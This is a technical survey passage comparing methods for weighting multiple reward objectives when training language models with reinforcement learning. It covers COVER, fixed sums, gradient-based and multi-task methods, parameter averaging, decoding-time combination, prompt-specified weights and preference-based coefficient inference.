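Most tests of automatic weighting come from the team that proposed the method and usually cover a few baselines on one or two models. Lu and Jiang, who both worked on the dynamic weighting paper, compared their own new method, COVER, with nine existing methods under the same training procedure. Six of the existing methods are the fixed sum with equal weights, the gradient-based weighting of Lu and colleagues, the Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, PAMA and MGDA. The other three come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. GradNorm gives larger gradients to objectives that lag behind, Nash-MTL sets the weights by solving a bargaining problem between objectives, and FAMO balances the rates at which the losses fall.

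The comparison included six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but not every combination. All ten methods were run on MATH-500 with three small models, and on IFEval with one. For the other four datasets, the detailed results include only the fixed sum and COVER, and most of the larger models were trained with only one method.

They say an objective suffers interference if its test score falls from its peak while another objective improves after that peak. The fall must be larger than the usual noise between evaluations and more than 15% of the range the score covered during the run. They chose 15% after seeing some of the results. Runs trained on accuracy alone never lost more than 11% of the range, while runs with three objectives lost between 23% and 45%. Such a fall counts even if the score ends far above where it started.

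### The model mattered more than the method

These are the runs on MATH-500 that met the definition, one run per method:

| Model | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With REINFORCE, 19 of the 30 runs interfered, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. The decline was more serious on the instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy started at 0.48, peaked between 0.53 and 0.58, and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 with every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model. The other methods therefore left it less accurate than before training. The base model's accuracy started at 0.02, so even its reduced final accuracy was a large gain.

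On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed sum showed interference under REINFORCE. Its accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens. This is weak evidence for automatic weighting, because under GRPO on the same model the fixed sum showed no interference and one of the automatic methods did.

Results also differed among the larger models. With gradient-based weights, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but on Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500. Responses from Qwen3-8B-Base shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, while those from the four other large models shortened to about 100.

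Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, but most of the decline on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base came from the two rewards other than accuracy. Between steps 20 and 40, Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only runs scored 0.51, close to the fixed-sum runs' 0.47. The accuracy-only runs ended at 0.535, which was 0.059 below their peak, while the fixed-sum runs ended at 0.359, which was 0.141 below theirs.

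The accuracy-only runs also reached 0.893 on clarity without any reward for it, compared with 0.992 for the fixed sum. The fixed sum lost accuracy and mainly gained shorter responses in return. The threshold for the brevity reward is a running average, so it drops as the model's responses get shorter. When trained on brevity alone, the model ended up writing two tokens per response and got every answer wrong.

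On the three small models, the gradients of different objectives mostly pointed in slightly similar directions or were nearly at right angles, so conflicts between them don't explain the losses in accuracy. Methods that resolve such conflicts had little to resolve. With MGDA, one of these methods, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method.

### A theorem that does not separate the models

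Lu and Jiang also offer a theoretical reason why models differ. If $V$ is the average combined score for a prompt and $V^*$ is the best possible one, their theorem gives

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(V^*-V),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{2B}\Big(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\,\sigma_{\max}\Big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability of the single best response, $s^*$ is its score and $B$ is an upper limit on scores. The constants $\gamma$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ describe how strongly the model's parameters affect its next-token scores. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can vanish only at the best possible score, so training cannot stall at a poor solution. Lu and Jiang suggest that when $\mu$ is small or negative, training may stall at solutions that favour the easy objectives.

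However, the theorem's own assumptions make $\mu$ negative for every model that isn't already optimal. They limit the probability of each token to $1-\varepsilon$, so for a best response of $L$ tokens, $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(L\varepsilon)$. $\gamma$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\max}$. The first term in the brackets is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. The inequality holds trivially when $\mu$ is negative, so it can't explain why Qwen3 fared better than Qwen2.5.

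### Instructions, programs and summaries

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. Lu and Jiang combined the share of instructions obeyed with brevity and a rough stand-in for helpfulness, which rises with the number of words up to 150. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results:

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions obeyed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
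| Fixed sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Gradient-based weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

The fixed sum, gradient-based weights and COVER differ by at most 0.03 on every objective. The Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but missed its brevity threshold of 0.85 by a wide margin. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation ended up producing one-token responses. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, however, it was one of two methods that finished with higher accuracy than COVER.

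The brevity column does not reliably show which method produces the shortest responses, because it compares the length of each model's responses with the average length of that model's own training responses. MGDA's responses received the full score for having at least 150 words, yet 96% of them also counted as brief.

The fixed sum also lowered the pass rate on short programs (MBPP) and the coverage of news summaries (XSum). The reward definitions help explain why coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Coverage measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the response, while faithfulness measures how much of the response's wording appears in the reference. A four-word summary can therefore score well on faithfulness and brevity while leaving out nearly everything. A minimum length, or a rule that counts faithfulness only above some level of coverage, would address this more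 directly than new weights.

### COVER

COVER starts from the covariance law, under which an objective improves if its reward varies together with the combined score. The method keeps each objective's covariance above a floor by raising the objective's weight when necessary. After each training step it does the following:

1. For every response, it averages the advantage over the tokens, after multiplying by GRPO's probability ratio and setting clipped tokens to zero.
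2. For each objective $m$, it computes the covariance between this number and the reward among responses to the same prompt, and averages over the batch to get $c_m$.
3. It smooths the result, $\bar c_m \to 0.9\,\bar c_m + 0.1\,c_m$, because single batches are noisy.
4. It compares the smoothed value with a target $c_m^*$ that a person has chosen, and multiplies the weight accordingly:

$$\lambda_m\;\longrightarrow\;\lambda_m\, \exp\!\big(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\ c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big)$$

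If every covariance is above its target, the weights don't change and COVER behaves like a fixed sum. No weight falls, though an objective's share of the total can. With the published step size of 0.05, a covariance of 0.10 and a target of 0.15, the weight rises by only 0.25% per step. The calculation needs no separate gradients and adds almost no computation to training.

The target largely determines the result. These are averages over three runs on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

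| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Brevity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The best setting raises final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, at the price of lower brevity and responses more than 60% longer. The fixed-sum runs peaked at 0.507 on average, so a developer who stopped them at the right moment would have had a more accurate model than COVER's final one. (Finding that moment takes validation data, and the model's responses might still have been long at that point.)

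Accuracy's covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached targets of 0.20 and above, and accuracy's weight rose at every step. If advantages have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance can't exceed the reward's standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it is at least 0.4 only when between 20% and 80% of responses pass. A target of 0.40 therefore mainly keeps increasing accuracy's weight, rather than setting a minimum for its covariance.

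Lu and Jiang list 0.15 as the usual accuracy target, but in the repeated runs that target did no better than the fixed sum. In their comparison of all ten methods, COVER did much better on the same model, with a fall of only 0.04, but that result comes from a single run. Either that run used a higher target or its result was partly due to chance.

A low covariance can also mean that the model has nothing left to learn on an objective. In the safety experiment, the harmlessness score was 0.999 before training and stayed there, but COVER raised harmlessness's weight at every step, from a third of the total to 71%. This had no visible ill effect because the reward hardly varied between responses, but it is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues recommend for saturated objectives. On GSM8K, accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 44%, mostly after accuracy had levelled off. Final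 accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 for the fixed sum.

COVER works best on slow declines. On MBPP it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, though brevity dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, when its share of the weight had risen only to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053, about the same as with the fixed sum, and faithfulness was lower.

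### An older dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning debated fixed sums in 2022 and 2023, mostly using much smaller models. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum of all losses with MGDA and several other specialised methods on image tasks and, using reinforcement learning, on up to 50 simulated robot tasks. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum once the researchers gave it standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping, and stabilised the reinforcement learning. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours per run, while three of the other methods took more than a week.

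In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also searched over the weights. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, with the share of French examples ranging from 10% to 90%. The specialised methods only reached points on the trade-off curve that fixed weights had also reached, and in most runs their weights barely changed. For Romanian and French, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave better test results than any specialised method.

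They also found that changing which three learning rates a team tries caused six to seven times as much variation in the best result as changing the random seed. Repeated runs at one learning rate can therefore make a small gain look more reliable than it is. Computing separate gradients cut the translation model's training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With a fixed sum, a model four times as deep trained at about the same speed and gave better results on both languages.

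Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that even perfectly tuned weights can miss some trade-offs. They studied a linear network in which the tasks share a few hidden units. If there are at least as many units as tasks, any positive weights let every task reach its best result at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and balanced outcomes may lie where the trade-off surface curves inward, which no weighting can select.

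An invented example shows how adding a task can create such a dent. A model has one hidden unit, and the ideal prediction for each task is an arrow of length 1. The unit chooses a direction, and each task's score is the squared length of its arrow's projection onto that direction. With two tasks, the possible scores trace an ellipse, so each trade-off on its outer edge has the highest weighted total for some choice of weights. With three tasks whose arrows all have inner products of −0.2 with one another, the best balanced outcome is (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), which totals 1.08. But (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) are also possible, and each totals 1.2. No choice of weights gives the balanced outcome a higher weighted total than all three of these.

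Choosing at random among the three unbalanced solutions gives an average of 0.4 on every task, which is higher than the balanced solution's score. Hu and colleagues also propose randomisation as a remedy, and it works the same way as the coin toss between full answers and refusals. In their experiments, specialised methods found balanced solutions that the fixed sum did not.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues asked whether specialised methods did better on common benchmarks, while Hu and colleagues asked whether a fixed sum can reach every possible trade-off. Neither result transfers directly to language models. In multi-task learning, a larger network can often serve every task because each has its own output. When several rewards score the same response, and one favours longer responses while another favours shorter ones,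 a larger model still cannot fully satisfy both.

### How well have teams tuned fixed weights on language models?

The search by Xin and colleagues sets a standard that recent tests on language models don't meet. Lu and colleagues tried three fixed weightings, and the SAW experiments used only equal weights. Lu and Jiang used equal weights everywhere except on IFEval, where they tried three others:

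| Weights (helpfulness, instructions, brevity) | Helpfulness | Instructions obeyed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

The run in the second row fixed the weights at COVER's averages over training. COVER obeyed more instructions than this run (0.714 compared with 0.676), and Lu and Jiang conclude that the timing of the weight changes matters as well as the average weights. But the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness, so COVER found a different trade-off and did not improve on every objective. None of the three alternatives gave instructions a weight above 0.35, although a higher weight is the obvious thing to try if a developer wants the model to obey more instructions.

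The MATH-500 comparison lacks control runs that use a fixed sum with half or three quarters of the weight on accuracy. COVER with a target of 0.40 moves its accuracy weight through that range during training. Without those runs, it is unclear how much of COVER's gain comes from changing the weights during training and how much from giving accuracy more weight.

### What carries over to the next model

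In the small-model runs, the choice of model was a better predictor of interference than the choice of weighting method. Gradient-based weights improved all three maths objectives on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but did not prevent interference on either of the small Qwen2.5 models. Success on one model and set of objectives therefore gives little reason to expect success on another, even with the same code and settings.

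Settings may not transfer within a model family either. COVER's best accuracy target on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was 0.40. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same target led to an average accuracy of 0.160 at step 210, compared with 0.307 for the fixed sum, though accuracy recovered to 0.401 by the end. Only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the fall and ended above the fixed sum, at 0.449 compared with 0.299. For some of these averages, the individual runs differed enormously, so even the ranking of the targets is uncertain. A developer can use a search on a small model to learn that interference is likely, but the best setting found there may be wrong for the large one.

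### Settings that remain

Automatic methods replace some or all of the weights with other choices:

| Method | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|
| Fixed sum | A weight for each objective |
| Hypervolume-guided weighting | Starting weights, reference point, formula for scaling the rewards |
| Gradient-based weighting | Step size, penalty for changing the weights |
| SAW | A minimum for any reward that can be zero or negative, optional priority weights |
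| MGDA and PAMA | The scale of each reward |
| GAPO | The power used to rescale gradients |
| RACO | A weight for each objective, size of the correction |
| Lagrangian | The main objective, a threshold for each of the others, step size |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Preference weights, an ideal point or a rule for setting it, smoothing constant or step size |
| GradNorm | Step size, how strongly to favour slow objectives |
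| Nash-MTL | Step size, number of iterations, upper limit on weights |
| FAMO | Step size, weight decay, margin below the initial loss |
| Multi-Task GRPO | Step size, balance between level and improvement, limit on new draws |
| MEAL | Share of answers to keep, constant for the reference weights |
| COVER | Starting weights, a covariance target for each objective, step size, smoothing rate |

The fixed sum, RACO, the Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and COVER all need at least one more number when a developer adds an objective. A Lagrangian threshold is usually the easiest to choose. COVER's target covariance is among the hardest, because a sensible value depends on how many responses currently pass, how much the reward varies and how it relates to the other rewards, all of which change during training.

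With gradient-based weighting, MGDA and SAW, a developer can add a reward without setting a weight for it by hand, but still has to check that the method's existing settings and the reward scales suit the new reward. The best check is probably a short trial on the new model, with a few fixed weightings for comparison. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy under the fixed sum peaked within about 40 steps and then fell, so a 100-step trial would have shown the decline.

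## Changing the weights after training

Most of the methods so far fix the balance between objectives by the end of training, whether a person or a formula sets the weights, so a customer who later wants shorter answers needs another training run. Other methods postpone the choice until somebody uses the model. They are designed to generalise in the easiest of the four senses, to new weights on the same objectives, but they also change how much work it takes to add an objective.

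### Averaging the parameters

In 2023 the simplest of these methods was to average trained models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\theta_k,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the full set of parameters of the copy trained on reward $k$, and the coefficients $\lambda_k$ act as reward weights. The result is a single model the same size as each copy, so it takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

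The average of two good networks can be a bad one, because a network multiplies many parameters together. If one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another by −2 and then by −3, both multiply it by 6, but their average multiplies it by 0. All the copies therefore have to start from the same pretrained model. Further training then moves the parameters only a short way, so the copies stay similar enough to average. Rame and colleagues note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

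Their working hypothesis is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every objective as the copies do on average. A service would get that average score by sending each request to a randomly chosen copy, as in the coin toss between full answers and refusals. If the hypothesis holds, a developer can do at least as well as the coin toss while running only one model.

This held in the main test, in which LLaMA-7B wrote summaries and two reward models scored them. The averaged models also roughly matched models trained separately on a range of fixed weights. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, however many weightings the team wanted to try.

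They also came fairly close to testing an added objective. For image captions, they trained five copies, each on a different measure of similarity to human captions, and increased the number of copies in the average from one to five. Each extra copy widened the range of measures on which the average did well, and none of the earlier copies needed retraining. But all five measures score similarity to the same human captions, so they probably conflict less than accuracy and brevity can. They also always gave the copies equal coefficients in the average.

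A coefficient of 0.3 doesn't have the same effect as a reward weight of 0.3. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that using the desired reward weights directly as coefficients lost up to 24.7% of the achievable weighted reward on a summarisation task. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged models with models trained directly for each weighting of a helpfulness reward and a safety cost. The average gap was 1.14 for averaging and 1.69 for picking a model from a fairly fine set of trained ones. Both methods covered the range of trade-offs usefully, but neither reliably reproduced the directly trained model. These results come from single runs.

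### Multiplying the probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the parameters alone and combine the models' output probabilities. Suppose that each model $k$ is the best possible one for its own reward, given a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the same reference model. This is the problem behind the covariance law, with $\eta = 1/\beta$, and it has the same solution:

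$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Now raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply:

$$\prod_k \pi_k^{w_k}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\sum_k w_k}\;e^{\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta}}{\prod_k Z_k^{w_k}}$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference model's probability appears once, and the exponential contains the weighted sum $R$ divided by $\beta$. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so rescaling removes it:

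$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the first formula with $R$ in place of $r_k$, so the product is the best model for the weighted sum under the same penalty, and it needs no training of its own. This result depends on all the models sharing the same $\beta$. If one model trained with half the $\beta$ of the others, its reward would count for twice its assigned weight.

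The derivation concerns whole responses, but there are far too many possible responses to rescale over, so Shi and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time and always choose the token with the highest product. Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.3}=0.49$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times 0.7}=0.37$, or about 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the rescaled values are about 0.43 and 0.57, and the choice switches to the second token.

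Averaging the probabilities at equal weights would give 0.55 and 0.45, nearly the same as the product rule. The two methods differ much more when one model gives a token almost no probability. If the second model gave the first token a probability of only 0.001, the product rule would give it 0.06 and the average 0.40.

Combining models token by token can give the wrong probabilities because it doesn't account for whether the models will agree later in the response. Suppose two models are each equally likely to start with X or Y. Only one ending can follow X, but two can follow Y. One model gives those two endings probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the exact formula gives the response that starts with X a probability of 62.5%, but sampling token by token from the product gives it 50%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may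 degrade performance.

In tests on LLaMA-2 7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging parameters when the rewards were weighted equally. Training on the weighted sum still gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour.

The method uses only probabilities, so it can also combine models of different sizes if they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code with two 13-billion-parameter models for safety and general quality. The coding model alone solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems, and the other two solved 26.2% and 27.4%. The combination solved 22.0% with nearly equal weights, fewer than any of the three models alone, and 45.1% with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model. The derivation doesn't cover combining models of different sizes,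 because they can't share a reference model. A person therefore still has to search for good weights, although testing each set of weights takes only an evaluation.

The method takes extra computation each time it is used, because every model has to run for every token. It also depends on models trained on one objective each, which can be poor. The model that Lu and Jiang trained on brevity alone gave two-token responses, and if it had much weight, the product rule might end most responses almost immediately. A drift penalty is the main protection against this.

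*MAVIS* (2025) avoids training a full model for each objective. Like the decoding method of Son and colleagues, it uses a value model for each reward and shifts the reference model's token probabilities using the weighted sum of the predicted rewards. The value models are trained independently, so adding an objective doesn't change the existing value models.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

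A single model can also learn to follow weights given as input. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a weight for each objective in front of every training prompt. With two objectives, there are eleven possible pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1. The method, MOC, maximises the sum of the rewards, weighted as the prompt specifies, and adds a penalty if the average rewards are too far from the weights themselves. It balances the sum and the penalty as MGDA would, but like PAMA it works with advantages and needs no separate gradients.

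The penalty requires rewards and weights to be on the same scale, so MOC subtracts each reward's running mean, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. An average reward becomes 1, and a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a target one standard deviation below the mean. If a team added a third objective and kept the weights equal, each target would fall to 0.33, or 1.33 standard deviations below the mean. The penalty would then hold back the old objectives more, and they would also count for less in the sum.

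He and colleagues trained Llama models on two pairs of objectives. These are the hypervolumes, where larger is better:

| Objectives | MOC | Rewards in Context | Separate fixed-weight runs | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Rewards in Context is an earlier method that writes the desired reward levels into the prompt and trains on examples. The comparison favours MOC somewhat, because the fixed-weight runs covered only five weightings. Even so, there is no obvious reason to expect a model that handles every weighting to beat one trained for a single weighting, let alone to double the hypervolume. The gap for humour and helpfulness may come more from how well each run trained than from the weights in the prompt.

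The paper also claims generalisation to "unseen preferences", meaning weights missing from the training list. MOC showed no obvious decline on four random sets of such weights, all applied to the same objectives as in training. The training list included both extremes and every tenth in between, so a new pair such as 0.35 and 0.65 always lay between two pairs used in training.

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a simpler training rule. For each prompt, they draw random reward weights and write them into the prompt, have the model write two responses, and score both with the weighted sum of the rewards. The model then learns to prefer the higher-scoring response. On dialogue and summaries, with two rewards each, this gave better trade-offs than averaging specialist models trained with reinforcement learning on one reward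 each. Specialists trained with the same preference method scored higher at the extremes, but averaging them gave worse results at intermediate weights, because each specialist did badly on the reward it wasn't trained on.

A user can change the weights of existing objectives by changing the numbers in the prompt. To add a new objective, the developer has to resume or repeat training with the new reward included, because the model wasn't trained with a weight for it. The model then has many more weightings to learn.

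### A few models for all weightings

If neighbouring weightings lead to similar models, a developer may not need a continuous range at all. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting. If $J_w(\pi)$ is the weighted reward of model $\pi$ minus any drift penalty, and $J_w^*$ is the best achievable value, then for every $w$ some model in the portfolio must satisfy

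$$J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,J_w^*-\delta$$

The PALM algorithm starts from a grid of weightings and trains a model only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. To show this without training, it needs an upper limit on the best score at an untried weighting. Each model's score changes linearly with the weights, so the best score halfway between two weightings can't exceed the average of the best scores at those two.

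Suppose the models P (0.9, 0.2), Q (0.6, 0.6) and S (0.3, 0.8) from the first section are the best models for accuracy weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. At a weight of 0.75, no model can score more than (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. P already scores 0.725, which is 97% of that limit. A developer who accepts a score up to 5% below the limit can skip the training run for this weight. The run at 0.25 can also be skipped, because S reaches 96% of the limit there. At the end, PALM removes any model whose weightings the others cover.

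Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio for $K$ objectives needs at most

$$K\Big(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)^{K-1}$$

models, where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the permitted relative and absolute errors. The bound is very loose. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, which allow a relative loss of up to 20% and some absolute loss besides, it permits 557 models for two objectives and about 232,000 for three. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller:

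| Task | Objectives | Weightings in the grid | Weightings tried | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the safety and assistant tasks, each "model" was a setting of Shi and colleagues' decoding method, so trying one required no training. PALM's worst losses were generally smaller than those of same-sized portfolios with evenly spaced or random weights. However, PALM used more computation to build its portfolios, because those baselines tried only as many weightings as they kept.

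The HelpSteer experiment also tested objectives that had played no part in training. The data came with 19 rewards, and Kim and colleagues built the portfolios on four of them. When they tested the same portfolios on weightings of all 19, the losses grew only moderately. But the team had picked the four by looking at the correlations among the rewards, and the result depends on the other fifteen resembling some combination of those four. It suggests that a new objective may need no new model if it overlaps with old ones, but gives little evidence about one that doesn't.

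When a new objective requires new models, the existing models are still the best for weightings that give that objective no weight. A developer could score them on the new reward and continue the search from there.

### Finding the coefficients automatically

Several recent methods choose the averaging coefficients automatically. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) combines a model trained on examples with one trained by reinforcement learning. It uses an optimiser to try 100 pairs of coefficients between 0 and 2, generates responses with each merged model, and scores them for consistency and for naturalness, as measured by a language model. *αTransfer* (2026) notes that such searches take a lot of compute for large models, and that gradient-based methods have to hold several models in memory. It proposes searching on a smaller model and transferring the coefficients to the larger one.

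Searching for the best merged model depends on accurate scores. In experiments on generating DNA sequences, *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) found it hard to pick the best of ten merged models, because the reward models were trained on limited data and didn't match the measure used in the final evaluation.

*Evolutionary Soups* varies the coefficients by prompt and by layer. A small network takes the model's internal state as input and sets the coefficient of each specialist. Kong and colleagues keep a population of such networks, make altered copies, and retain those that add most to the hypervolume. The user's weights then select one network from the final population. The method achieved the best hypervolume among the adjustable methods on all three tasks. But the small network has one output per specialist, so adding an objective would require changing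 the network and running the evolution again.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer the coefficients from choices between pairs of outputs. If $\boldsymbol{d}$ holds the differences between the two outputs' standardised rewards, scaled so that the largest is 1 in size, they assume that the user prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\boldsymbol{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{d}/\tau}}$$

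where $\tau$ describes how inconsistent the choices are. Before any choices, all the weights are equal. Each choice makes some weights more plausible than others, and the average over the plausible ones supplies the coefficients. The team averaged 29 specialists for radiology summaries, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. After 100 choices by simulated users, the personalised models beat the equal average in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons. A simpler estimate that picks the single best-fitting weights often produced outputs that the users liked even more, so the choices matter more than this particular way of processing them.

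This approach could help with a new objective, though the experiments keep the set of specialists fixed. Because people choose between whole outputs, a developer could score the old pairs on the new reward and estimate its coefficient from users' existing choices. This would work only if the outputs in those pairs differed on the new objective, since choices between equally safe outputs contain no information about how much users value safety.

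### What an added objective costs

| Method | Changing the weights | Adding an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | A new average | One more trained model and a coefficient |
| Multi-objective decoding | New exponents | One more trained model with the same reference and penalty, a weight, and more computation per token |
| Value models, as in *MAVIS* | New weights in the sum | One more value model and a weight |
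| Weights in the prompt | A different prompt | Further training on weightings that include the new objective |
| Portfolio | Another model from the set | Scores for the old models and a further search |

Even with averaging and decoding, the old reward weights can stop being right. When multi-objective decoding is exact, it gives the same model as training on the weighted sum, so any harm that brevity does to accuracy remains. Someone still has to notice the harm and choose another weight, or supply preferences from which a program can infer one.

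A fourth objective adds 220 weightings to the grid, and ordinary training needs a separate run for each. If a developer instead trains one specialist model for the new objective, they can test all 220 by evaluating combinations of four models. That fixed weights don't carry over to new objectives is a much weaker objection when replacing them takes one training run and some evaluations, at least if the combined models come close enough to directly trained ones. A model that reads its weights from the prompt has no such shortcut unless it can also use a description of a new objective, because otherwise it can only respond to the objective labels it was trained on.

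## Objectives given in words or by examples

A sentence such as "the response should be concise" can steer a model that was never trained on brevity as an objective, because the model learned what "concise" means in pretraining. Several teams have therefore replaced the list of weights with written descriptions or with examples of better and worse answers. A developer can then add an objective without adding a weight for it, and some of these methods have been tested on objectives they weren't set up for.

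### Rewriting an answer to fit a description

By their own account, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, were the first to try this with several objectives at once. It is an early result, built on Llama 2 and a smaller relative. MetaAligner is a separate model that rewrites the answers of another model. (MEAL, which predicts numerical weights from the prompt, has a similar name but works differently.)

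The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for each objective marking one answer as better or the two as equal. For each pair, the team groups the objectives by whether the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie. They shuffle the descriptions of the objectives within each group and insert them into an instruction to edit an answer. For objectives on which one answer wins, the losing answer is the text to edit and the winner is the target. For ties, the instruction is to write an equally good version.

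MetaAligner can learn opposite edits from one pair of answers. In the paper's example, a user asks which country in Asia the assistant likes. One answer names Kolkata and Xi'an, and the other names Thailand and Japan for their culture. The first scores higher on humour (0.43 to 0.29), and the second on helpfulness (0.37 to 0.12) and harmlessness (2.17 to 2.15). MetaAligner therefore learns to turn the first answer into the second to improve harmlessness and helpfulness, and to do the reverse to improve humour. The labels don't record the size of each difference, so the gap of 0.02 in harmlessness, which is probably noise, counts as much as any other.

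In three training stages, MetaAligner learns to return an answer unchanged, then to rewrite it into an equally good one, and finally to turn a worse answer into a better one. Skipping the second stage lowered the average win rate of the 7-billion-parameter version by about 3.5 points on two datasets, while skipping the first lowered it by less than one point.

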